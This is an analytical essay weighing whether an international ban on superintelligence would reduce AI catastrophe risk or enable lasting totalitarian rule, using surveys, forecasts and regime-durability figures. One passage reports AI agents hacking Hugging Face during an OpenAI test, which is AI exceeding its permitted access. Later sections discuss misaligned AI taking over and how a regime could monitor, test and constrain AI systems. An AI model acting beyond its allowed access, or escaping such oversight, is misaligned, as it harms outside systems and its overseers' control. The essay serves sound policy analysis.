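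*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) comes from V-Dem, a project in which thousands of scholars and country experts score political systems. The report counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, compared with 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic.

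The size of the decline in democracy depends on whether countries are weighted by population. If every country counts equally, the level of democracy has fallen by 10 percent since 2012, to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, to its 1978 level. V-Dem is measuring the loss of democratic qualities, and most autocracies are far from totalitarian. According to Re: Russia, a site that analyzes Russian affairs, the report's editor, Staffan Lindberg, notes that autocracy is spreading more slowly than in the twentieth century and usually stops short of that period's violence and consolidation. Ten of the 18 countries becoming more democratic were recovering from an earlier slide, so many such declines are still reversible.

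For the first time in over fifty years, V-Dem does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. The country's score for how well Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, to its lowest level in more than a century, although elections remained largely unaffected. China is among the least democratic countries. Under MIRI's draft, these two governments would hold the vetoes and supply the inspectors. Without a ban, they are also the most likely to control the most capable AI. Democratic decline in the United States therefore raises the risk of tyranny with or without a ban, and V-Dem's findings do not show in which case it rises more.

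### Whether a ban would lower or raise the risk

Some people think a ban would reduce the risk of tyranny by blocking technology that a tyrant could use to keep control. 80,000 Hours believes that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to stable totalitarianism depend on advanced AI. If governments prevented anybody from building such systems, it would be very hard to create a robot army that needs no human officers or to gain a lead in AI large enough to defeat every rival. Alexander suggests that a pause might make dictatorship less likely, and he counts this as one reason to pause.

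A ban's protection depends on where governments set the limit. A coup may not require superintelligence. Davidson's robot soldiers would only have to match human soldiers, so a ban that allowed AI up to that level would leave most of the danger in place. A low training ceiling such as MIRI's would do more to prevent a coup, provided that developers could not reach the same abilities by improving existing models. A temporary ban would only postpone some of the risk, because the danger of a coup would return when governments eventually allowed someone to build superintelligence. Whoever ran the ban's monitoring system would then be well placed to attempt one. Institutions might be better or worse by that time.

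Critics of a ban fear the institutions that governments would build to enforce it, and 80,000 Hours lists the capture of such institutions among the routes to stable totalitarianism. MIRI concedes that its "off switch" would carry some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argues that careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce it. Another of Caplan's conditional estimates suggests that he would side with the critics. He thought that cheap genetic tests for personality would lower the chance of lasting totalitarianism to 3 percent if people could make their own reproductive choices, but raise it to 10 percent if governments regulated the tests extensively. In his view, giving a government control of a powerful technology can be more dangerous than letting it spread.

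The two mechanisms would combine badly if the enforcers did not obey the ban themselves. Governments might exempt their own military laboratories, or one of them might cheat. The ban would then remove competitors who might have kept up, giving the cheating government the exclusive access that Davidson warns about. Its project would start from less advanced AI than it would in a race, so rivals would have some time to notice. But they might not notice, because the governments most likely to cheat are the ones that run the inspections.

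Caplan's figures allow a rough comparison of these effects. Suppose the risk of lock-in this century is 0.3 percent without a ban, and a ban would halve it, removing 0.15 percentage points. Suppose also that the ban's main danger is that it might lead to a single world government. Caplan's 25 percent risk under a world government over a thousand years is about 3 percent a century at a constant rate. The ban would then raise the total risk only if it had more than about a 5 percent chance of producing a world government early enough in the century for that rate to apply. If the risk without a ban were 5 percent, in line with the higher guesses, halving it would remove 2.5 points, and even an 80 percent chance of a world government would not cancel that reduction.

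People who think AI-enabled tyranny is likely therefore have more reason to expect a ban to reduce the risk of tyranny, provided that the ban really withholds the technology. Those who think such tyranny is unlikely have more reason to worry about the enforcers. But the calculation depends on assumptions that could be badly wrong. The halving is invented. Caplan's rate would be higher if he expected unification to come late in the thousand years, and that would lower the 5 percent threshold. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that two or three enforcing powers could divide the world between them without forming one government, and it covers only a century, although a captured world government could become totalitarian later.

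### Evidence for each view

The effect of a ban depends partly on how much control governments can exert with existing AI. Researchers could compare autocracies that use AI surveillance heavily with similar ones that do not, and see whether rulers in the first group face fewer successful protests and coups. If they do, existing AI already helps rulers keep power, and a ban on more capable systems would prevent less than its advocates hope. The effect also depends on how fast armies replace soldiers with machines. Where commanders still need thousands of people to obey them, the danger Davidson describes is further off, and a ban has more time to prevent it.

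The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades, and no government has used it to rule other people. This offers some reassurance about enforcing a ban whose inspectors only count chips and measure electricity. It is weak evidence about a ban whose members could also disable chips remotely or bomb data centers, because the agency has never had such powers. Inspectors of AI use might also have to read what ordinary people write, which the agency's inspectors do not do.

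A treaty's text would provide evidence before anyone enforced it. The case that a ban lowers the risk would be stronger if the limits covered military and intelligence projects, if other countries could inspect the enforcers, and if the powers lapsed unless members renewed them. An exemption for national security would be a serious warning sign. A clause letting police use inspection data in unrelated cases would be another, because the American phone-records program grew out of a power Congress had granted for a narrower purpose.

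The earliest evidence would come when governments first considered extending the ban, which more efficient training methods would probably force them to do within a few years. If legislatures debated extensions in public and sometimes refused them, the critics' argument would be much weaker. If officials extended their own powers in secret, or during an emergency they had declared themselves, the estimated risk of lock-in under the ban should rise sharply.

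## Estimating how a ban changes the chance of AI catastrophe

A ban lowers the chance of AI catastrophe by the baseline risk multiplied by the share of that risk that the ban removes. The baseline is the chance of catastrophe without a ban, and thousands of people have estimated something close to it. Estimates of the share have to rest mostly on arguments about how governments, companies and researchers would behave under a ban.

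### Estimates of the baseline risk

The best-known estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which contacted about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. Respondents were randomly assigned different versions of the question. The median answer was 5 percent for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 percent, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. When the question covered only the next 100 years, the median was 5 percent.

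Researchers' answers varied widely around these medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that the middle 90 percent of their answers to the broad question ran from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI models, whose answers varied far less and had a median of 10 percent. The models' answers add little evidence, because the models learned from text that probably includes the published surveys.

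Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median estimate was also 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. This answers the charge of bias, but it means many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject.

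In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty. In 2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers for their greatest worry about AI. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and misuse and misinformation were much more common answers. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

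In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median expert saw a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 3 percent and 0.4 percent. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others. In a later study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed, summarized on the EA Forum, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

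Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no link between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risk, so the superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of progress do not show that the experts are right about extinction.

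The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, from May and June 2026, depend on how fast AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These figures define a catastrophe by deaths, so they would miss a permanent loss of control that left most people alive.

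Estimates are much higher when "catastrophe" includes less severe harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. On average, the experts put the chance of such harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent if nobody adds new safeguards. This is not an estimate of extinction risk. They put the risk from AI-driven centralization of power above 10 percent, even with practical safeguards. The study's scale of harm listed authoritarian lock-in as a catastrophe, but the figures are not a basis for ranking the two dangers because, as Saeri and colleagues note, the thresholds for different harms may not be equally bad.

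The table shows how the events and periods differ.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | No limit | 5% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
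| Worried experts and skeptics in the study of 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5% |

Well-known people disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that people define "doom" differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI puts the figure above 95 percent. Some of the higher estimates come from people who build or study AI systems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems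 pursue the goals people intend, publicly put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

Yudkowsky's figure goes with the argument he and Nate Soares made in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think nobody can reliably choose the goals of systems trained with today's methods, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would end humanity. Their near-certainty is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with these methods, so it isn't by itself a baseline for this century. If there were a 60 percent chance of somebody doing so this century, and a 95 percent chance of extinction if they did, the baseline would be 57 percent.

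Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One of its staff expected a smaller effect on experts, who had already thought about the question, but the institute did not test this in its tournament.

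In 2026 AI improved faster than many forecasters had expected. In February, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, who work on extreme risks, gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could do over 90 percent of jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute's broader panel expected human-level AI at mental work around 2050. The panel also expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to handle software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, succeeding four times in five, but an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. AI also acted outside its limits in documented cases, as when agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Such cases show that AI can damage outside systems and that developers' barriers can fail, but not that a system would pursue a lasting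 goal of its own, defeat people trying to stop it, or have the means to kill everyone. Anybody who trusted developers to contain their systems should now raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but somebody who doubts that AI could ever overpower humanity has less reason to.

Like the estimates of lasting totalitarianism, these figures already allow for some government action. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

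### What reduces the share a ban removes

The 2026 forecasts give a rough idea of how much a ban could achieve. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 10 percent if progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow, so a ban that moved the world from rapid to slow progress would cut the estimated risk by 80 percent. But progress might be slow even without a ban. Suppose a forecaster accepts those estimates and thinks rapid progress has a 50 percent chance without a ban and a 10 percent chance with one. The ban would then lower her estimate of the risk from 6 percent to 2.8 percent, a little over half. These figures also assume that the pace itself causes the danger. Experts did say that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some unknown feature of AI might make it both quick to improve and hard to control, in which case a ban would change only the speed.

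In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, argued that inspectors could find secret AI projects. The largest data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power, and he estimates that about three factories make all the most advanced AI processors, so inspectors could track new chips as they leave. He is less confident about finding small data centers and thinks it would be very hard to check compliance with a ban on research. A secret project run by one of the enforcing governments would be even harder to catch.

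In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) doubt that anyone could monitor compliance. They write that inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which countries and companies would refuse to give competitors. Scher's proposals try to avoid the need for such access. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could answer users' questions but not exchange the large amounts of data that training requires. They could also rerun a small sample of a data center's work on other machines and check that the results match. Both methods are at an early stage, and better ways of training across distant sites could defeat the first.

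**States that refuse.** McBride and Thierer argue that countries break agreements when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that AI safety treaties will never bind illiberal governments. A treaty would therefore, they say, limit the United States while its rivals caught up or moved ahead. MIRI answers that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all production of advanced chips. Countries outside it would struggle to replace their chips as these wore out or became obsolete. The coalition could also refuse to import AI services from those countries, which would reduce what companies there earned by ignoring the rules. MIRI accepts that no partial agreement can remove the whole risk, and that the most careful developers might slow down while reckless ones continued.

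MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as evidence that governments can act against a country seeking a forbidden technology. The two cases suggest that pressure can delay a weapon, but North Korea built its bomb despite severe sanctions. If one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, an AI ban that let one country succeed as North Korea did would fail.

Companies could exploit the same gap. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* describes a developer that breaks the rules in a lax country and then profits from the result in a stricter one. No national regulator can review everything a company does abroad, so Pearce thinks a treaty needs some international oversight of companies themselves.

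MIRI disagrees most deeply with McBride and Thierer about what a cheating government would gain. If the government could control superintelligence, cheating would give it an enormous advantage, and distrust between rivals would be reasonable. If it couldn't, the system would kill the cheaters too, which is why Scher calls superintelligence self-destructive in a way that nuclear weapons are not. Compliance depends on what leaders believe, so a leader who thinks his own scientists can control the system has a reason to cheat even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that they can't.

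A treaty could also fail inside a country whose leaders meant to keep it. In China, regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials, whose careers benefit from growth, often protect the companies they are supposed to police. After Beijing adopted a plan against air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A province with a prized AI company might hide training runs in the same way. Central inspectors could help again, and China's civil nuclear agencies already work with international inspectors. But central inspectors would not help if the national leadership decided to cheat, and it will have less reason to comply once China can make its own advanced chips.

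More efficient algorithms could bring a dangerous training run below MIRI's ceiling within a few years, which is why its draft limits research as well as chips. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. That is plausible for a poor country working alone, but much less so if researchers elsewhere keep publishing useful methods. In that case, a ban would remove the largest share of the risk in its first years and a smaller share afterwards.

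A ban could collapse if its members leave, as countries have left several arms agreements once the limits stopped suiting them. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia left the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. MIRI recognizes that its agreement could fall apart faster if members discovered a forbidden project and were not sure they could stop it, because some might then abandon the agreement and join the race themselves. The resulting race, among governments that suspected one another of cheating, could be more dangerous than the one the ban had interrupted.

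**War over enforcement.** MIRI's draft would let governments attack AI hardware as a last resort, and a strike on a nuclear power's data centers could start a much larger war. For people with low estimates of AI risk, this could cancel the benefit of a ban. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, about twice the figure for AI. On those estimates, a ban that removed 40 percent of the AI risk would lower it by about 0.9 points. If the ban also made nuclear catastrophe one-fifth more likely, that would add 0.8 points and almost cancel the gain. For someone who puts the AI risk at 20 percent, the same ban would remove 8 points, far more than the added nuclear risk.

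### Postponing superintelligence and preventing it

A permanent ban that worked would prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence, while a ten-year ban might only delay it. Many forecasts stop at 2100, which can make a delay look like prevention. If humanity were certain to be destroyed in 2095 and a ban delayed this to 2105, the estimated risk by 2100 would fall to zero. People alive in 2095 would gain ten years, but the long-term risk would not change.

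Advocates expect the extra years to reduce the risk itself. Scher thinks plans that rely on American companies keeping a short lead over China leave perhaps a couple of months to solve every safety problem. He compares developers to people driving toward a cliff in fog, who know the edge is getting closer but cannot see it. A longer delay would give researchers time to learn how to align AI systems, and engineers time to build chips that can reliably report how their owners use them. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly so that countries outside the agreement could not hire them cheaply.

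If a ban were so broad that scientists could not study how AI systems go wrong, ten years might pass with little progress on safety. Nora Belrose and other critics in the 2023 debate about a pause feared this, because they think researchers learn about alignment mainly by working with capable models. Advocates of a ban can point out that researchers would still have the existing models, which nobody fully understands. Whether lessons from those models would apply to a superintelligence is one of the main disagreements about alignment, and a ban would not settle it.

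Critics also fear a sudden jump when the ban ends. If training methods became three times more efficient each year while governments prohibited large training runs, training would be about 59,000 times more efficient after ten years. The first developer to use all the improvements at once could skip every intermediate system from which people might have learned. Restrictions that halved the pace of research would cut the gain to 243-fold, and a limit on chip production would reduce the jump further. Plan A proposes that governments raise the training ceiling gradually instead of removing it in one day, but they couldn't do this if the treaty collapsed.

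The other fear is that less careful developers would take the lead. A ban would bind the companies that obey laws, so whoever ignored it would face weaker competition. This worry is strongest for a ban in one country and weakest for an agreement that covers nearly all advanced chips. If the ban failed, the careful companies could restart, but they would have less money and fewer staff, and their rivals might already be ahead.

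### One worked case

Suppose the chance of AI catastrophe without a ban is 10 percent. This matches Ord's estimate and the 2026 experts' figure for rapid progress, though the two estimates are for different events. Suppose also that a ban has a 60 percent chance of holding for its intended period, and that using the time well would remove two-thirds of the risk. If a failed ban leaves the risk unchanged, the ban removes 0.6 × 2/3, or 40 percent, of the risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, to 6 percent. Halving either the baseline or the share of risk removed would halve the benefit.

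| Baseline risk | Share the ban removes | Fall in risk | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4 points | 6% |
| 5% | 40% | 2 points | 3% |
| 10% | 20% | 2 points | 8% |
| 5% | 20% | 1 point | 4% |

The assumption that a failed ban does no harm favors the ban. If a ban's collapse made catastrophe a quarter more likely than with no ban, the 40 percent chance of failure would add 0.4 × 1/4, or a tenth, to the baseline risk. The ban would then reduce the risk by 30 percent, or 3 percentage points. With a 30 percent chance of holding, it would reduce the risk by only 2.5 percent, and a slightly lower chance would make the ban harmful even without counting the risk of tyranny.

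Disagreement about the baseline risk usually changes the answer more than disagreement about the ban's effect. The two groups in the study of 22 people gave baselines of 20 and 0.12 percent, which differ by a factor of about 170. A ban that removed 40 percent of the risk would lower it by 8 percentage points under the first baseline and about 0.05 under the second, a gap that no plausible argument about inspections could close.

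People who think alignment is extremely hard start from a high baseline risk, but they should also expect a short delay to remove a smaller share of it. If the baseline were 90 percent and ten years of research removed a tenth of it, the risk would fall by 9 percentage points. Someone who thought alignment was moderately hard might start from 20 percent and expect the same ten years to remove half, a fall of 10 points. Near-certainty of extinction is therefore a much better argument for a ban that lasts until researchers have solved the problem than for one that expires on a fixed date.

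## Judging how permanent each outcome would be

Extinction is permanent by definition. A loss of human control is permanent only if the AI systems in charge keep both their power and their goals, though it is hard to see how people would take control back from systems that outthink them. Totalitarian rule has so far always ended or softened, except in North Korea. Critics of a ban therefore need a reason to expect the next totalitarian order to last, and they usually cite AI, which a ban would withhold.

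### How totalitarian rule has ended

According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian regimes have fallen or become milder because of foreign rivals, resistance at home, or succession, when a leader dies or steps down and someone less committed takes over.

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after 12 years. They also defeated Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia for under four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. New leaders changed the Soviet Union twice. The regime killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991, six years after Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader. It had ruled for 74 years, although 80,000 Hours gives 79. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death in 1976, and its Communist Party still governs. North Korea, founded in 1948, has lasted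 78 years and passed power from father to son twice.

A party can stay in power long after its totalitarian rule ends. Mao governed China for 27 years and Stalin dominated the Soviet Union for about 25. North Korea is the only one of these regimes that has kept nearly all its control over its people for more than two generations.

Resistance at home has the weakest record of the three. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, examined 355 autocracies since 1900 and classed twenty as products of violent social revolution. Of those twenty, 71 percent lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of the others. China's Communists stayed in power through the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and Cuba's through the loss of their Soviet patron. When Hitler's army overran the western Soviet Union in 1941, Stalin withdrew to his country house. By one account, when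 colleagues came to find him there, he expected them to arrest him. They did not arrest him, and his government survived.

Levitsky and Way think that early wars against counterrevolutionaries explain this toughness. The regimes that win them end up with a united elite, a loyal army and police, and no rival organizations. Levitsky and Way do not count the Nazis as revolutionary, because Hitler took office through existing institutions with the help of state officials. A faction that captured the body enforcing an AI ban would come to power in much the same way. Judging by past cases, it would be among the more fragile autocracies, although it would inherit a working surveillance system and might have no foreign enemies.

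### Caplan's succession dilemma

Bryan Caplan thinks succession largely decides how long totalitarian rule lasts. In the part of his chapter that Econlib (2005) published, he argues that a regime with rivals needs heirs who know the outside world, but these heirs are the most likely to lose faith in the system. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

Japan's history shows on a small scale how isolation removes the need to keep up with rivals. While the country was isolated, its rulers almost completely suppressed the use of guns. They took up firearms again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government that suppressed a technology would have no foreign powers to pressure it to reverse course.

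Caplan (2010) made the point about succession more bluntly in a blog post on the Soviet collapse, writing that Gorbachev's generation was not evil enough to keep power and that a Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in office. Readers objected that terror would not have revived a failing economy, and asked how a system that rewards ruthlessness had promoted a man like Gorbachev. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, a book-club discussion of the treatise inside Orwell's *1984*, another reader suggested that successors so often lost their nerve because they had seen Western prosperity. If so, a world government would, by removing foreign rivals, also remove much of what makes succession dangerous to a totalitarian regime.

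Luck may have played a larger part than Caplan allows. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) argues, contrary to the conventional view, that Nikita Khrushchev and Deng won their power struggles through prestige, manipulation and coercion. The reforms that followed may then have depended on which contender happened to win. China also fits the dilemma only in part. Its officials have traded with richer countries and studied in them for more than forty years, and the party softened its rule without giving up power.

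### What lasting a thousand years requires

If a regime's collapse rate, meaning its chance of ending in a given year, stays constant at r, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)^n. At 1 percent a year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the rate has to satisfy (1 − r)^1000 = 0.5, which gives about 0.07 percent a year.

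Levitsky and Way's figures provide a starting point. If 71 percent of revolutionary regimes last thirty years, they end at an average rate of about 1.1 percent a year. The 19 percent figure for other regimes implies a rate of about 5.4 percent a year.

| Collapse rate per year | What it describes | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | Other autocracies since 1900 | 0.4% | Practically zero |
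| 1.1% | Revolutionary autocracies since 1900 | 32% | 0.001% |
| 1% | A round figure | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | Hypothetical | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | The rate for an even chance of a thousand years | 93% | 50% |

Even the most durable kind of autocracy would have to become about sixteen times less likely to collapse each year to have a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years. This is a good reason to doubt that a tyranny built with twentieth-century methods would be permanent.

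The historical record is a weaker guide to how long a regime would last when the methods of control may change. Suppose an analyst is 99 percent sure that a future world regime would have a 1 percent chance of ending each year, but sees a 1 percent chance that new technology would push that rate close to zero. The chance of the regime lasting a thousand years is then about 1 percent, some 230 times higher than the 0.004 percent in the table, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. The analyst cannot use the historical record to rule that case out, because no past regime had the technology.

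The formula also measures the end of a regime, but one dictatorship often replaces another. If conspirators overthrew a world government and kept its cameras and police, tyranny would continue under a new regime. So tyranny itself could end at a lower rate than any estimate based on the fall of governments.

### How AI could hold a regime in place

People who worry about lock-in long had little technical work to cite. Karnofsky's case that this century may be the most important in history relied partly on the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) he called his own treatment of that idea "pretty hand-wavy". In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen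 goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

A founder who leaves only a written text loses control of its meaning, because readers centuries later face questions it doesn't address. With AGI, the founder could instead store a mind that understands the regime's goal in detail, either an AI or a digital copy of a human brain. Later officials could ask it what to do. Computers can keep such a mind unchanged by storing several copies and using the majority version of each piece of data. If each copy independently had a 1 percent chance of an error in a given piece, a majority of three would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. Keeping copies on several continents would protect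 the goal against fires and earthquakes.

Davidson fears that automation would help plotters seize power. It would also help a regime keep power, since an institution run by AGI would have no people in it who could refuse an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that it would be much easier to guarantee the permanent loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones.

This step requires a solution to the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime would face an easier version of that problem than AI companies do. The regime would need only human-level systems, so it would not have to control a superintelligence. It could forbid competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive safety checks. Its AI would only need to share its goals roughly, since a dictator might prefer even an imperfect handover to generations of unpredictable human heirs.

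An AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals. To prevent this, the regime could often restart its systems from a tested state and have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones. For important decisions, it could run several copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their answers. It could also test systems in simulated emergencies that they could not distinguish from real ones. If some line of thought regularly made their goals unstable, the regime could ban it or, in an extreme case, stop philosophy and technical progress altogether. *AGI and Lock-in* treats alignment and drift as the least certain parts of the argument.

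**Surviving attacks and disasters.** The argument assumes that the regime already dominates the world militarily and economically. It would then have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or founding space colonies beyond its reach. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. Chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost $87,600 a year, and watching everyone would cost about six times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and one decade at the fastest rate would cut the cost to about $290 a person per year. Natural disasters would pose little danger, because an AI-run state could keep running on nuclear power through a volcanic winter.

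Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years if it stays on Earth and accepts stagnation. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it meets an alien civilization.

They cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that if people stopped aging, the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years, presumably because coups, revolts and wars remove most dictators before old age does. This weakens the popular fear of an immortal dictator, since life extension alone would do little for a regime that still depended on human supporters.

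### Whether a ban would withhold the technology

The strongest form of lock-in thus depends on AI that can replace people throughout a government. An effective ban would prevent anyone from building such AI, so a tyranny would still need human soldiers and human heirs. People who fear that a ban would lead to permanent tyranny have to explain how a tyranny could become permanent without the banned technology.

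As with coups, a ban gives this protection only if its limit is low enough, because the lock-in described in *AGI and Lock-in* requires only human-level AI. Scher and colleagues set a low limit partly to stop development before AI can automate AI research. A limit that achieved this would also prevent most of the AI capabilities a permanent regime needs.

Weaker AI, including the surveillance tools that governments already have, could still make it very hard to organize a revolt.

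| What ended past regimes | What could remove it | Does that require human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | A world government, or one country's overwhelming military lead | Not for a government formed by treaty, though probably for a lead large enough to dominate every other power |
| Resistance at home | Surveillance, censorship and automated weapons | Probably not |
| Succession | AI that holds the founder's goals and commands the state | Yes, unless isolation alone keeps heirs loyal |

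If the three forces contributed equally to the 1.1 percent annual collapse rate of revolutionary regimes, a world government with good surveillance would remove the first two and leave about 0.38 percent a year from succession. It would have a 68 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 2 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, the latter roughly two thousand times the historical figure. The equal split is invented, and if Caplan is right that succession depends on outside comparisons, the remaining rate would be lower. Surveillance with weaker AI could therefore support a tyranny for centuries, which is long enough to count as totalitarian lock-in, but probably not for a million years.

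*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that AI well below human level in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, might be enough for extreme stability. Nobody has worked out what that combination would be.

The larger gap in the reply is that the enforcers might cheat. A government that secretly built AGI while stopping everyone else from doing so would closely resemble the dominant institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. It could also take its time over alignment, because inspectors would already be suppressing its competitors.

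A regime that captured a ban would not have to be permanent at the start. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a regime could become stable in stages, first securing a few decades and then using them to secure a few centuries. A world tyranny with a collapse rate of 1 percent a year has a 74 percent chance of surviving thirty years. If it used those years to build loyal AGI, its low odds of lasting a thousand years by ordinary means would no longer apply. So a ban protects against permanent tyranny only as long as the people in charge obey it themselves.

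Rulers who took power by warning that advanced AI would kill everyone might have reasons to obey a ban on it. They may believe the warning, and a regime without rivals has less need of better technology. But fear of revolt would give them a reason to break the ban, since loyal machines would protect them from generals and heirs.

### Which danger is harder to reverse

Scher and colleagues accept that AI could be used for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression, and that the results might be unprecedented catastrophes, but they think humanity "can probably survive them". They consider superintelligence that can permanently disempower humanity a greater and "more irreversible" danger. Extinction would rule out any recovery, while people can still overthrow or outlive a police state.

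The critics answer that survival is the wrong test, since 80,000 Hours and Toby Ord both put some dystopias that people survive in the same class as extinction. If *AGI and Lock-in* is right, a regime could make its rule irreversible with AI that remained an obedient tool and never became superintelligent.

Scher and colleagues partly agree. When they defend their proposed agreement against the charge of authoritarianism, they warn that a few people in control of an aligned superintelligence could impose permanent authoritarian rule. This is consistent with their claim that tyranny is survivable, provided that claim covers only tyrannies that run on weaker AI. The collapse rates of past regimes support the claim for those cases, but it is much less secure for a tyranny with loyal human-level AI.

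How secure a totalitarian regime could be depends on how hard AI alignment is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that if nobody solves alignment and development continues anyway, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world. A dictator would lose control along with everyone else. Somebody who shares MIRI's pessimism about alignment can therefore reasonably rank superintelligence as the more permanent danger, because humans could only run tyrannies that might eventually fall. Somebody who expects researchers to solve alignment fairly easily should doubt that ranking, since easy alignment makes extinction less likely and AI loyal to a dictator more likely.

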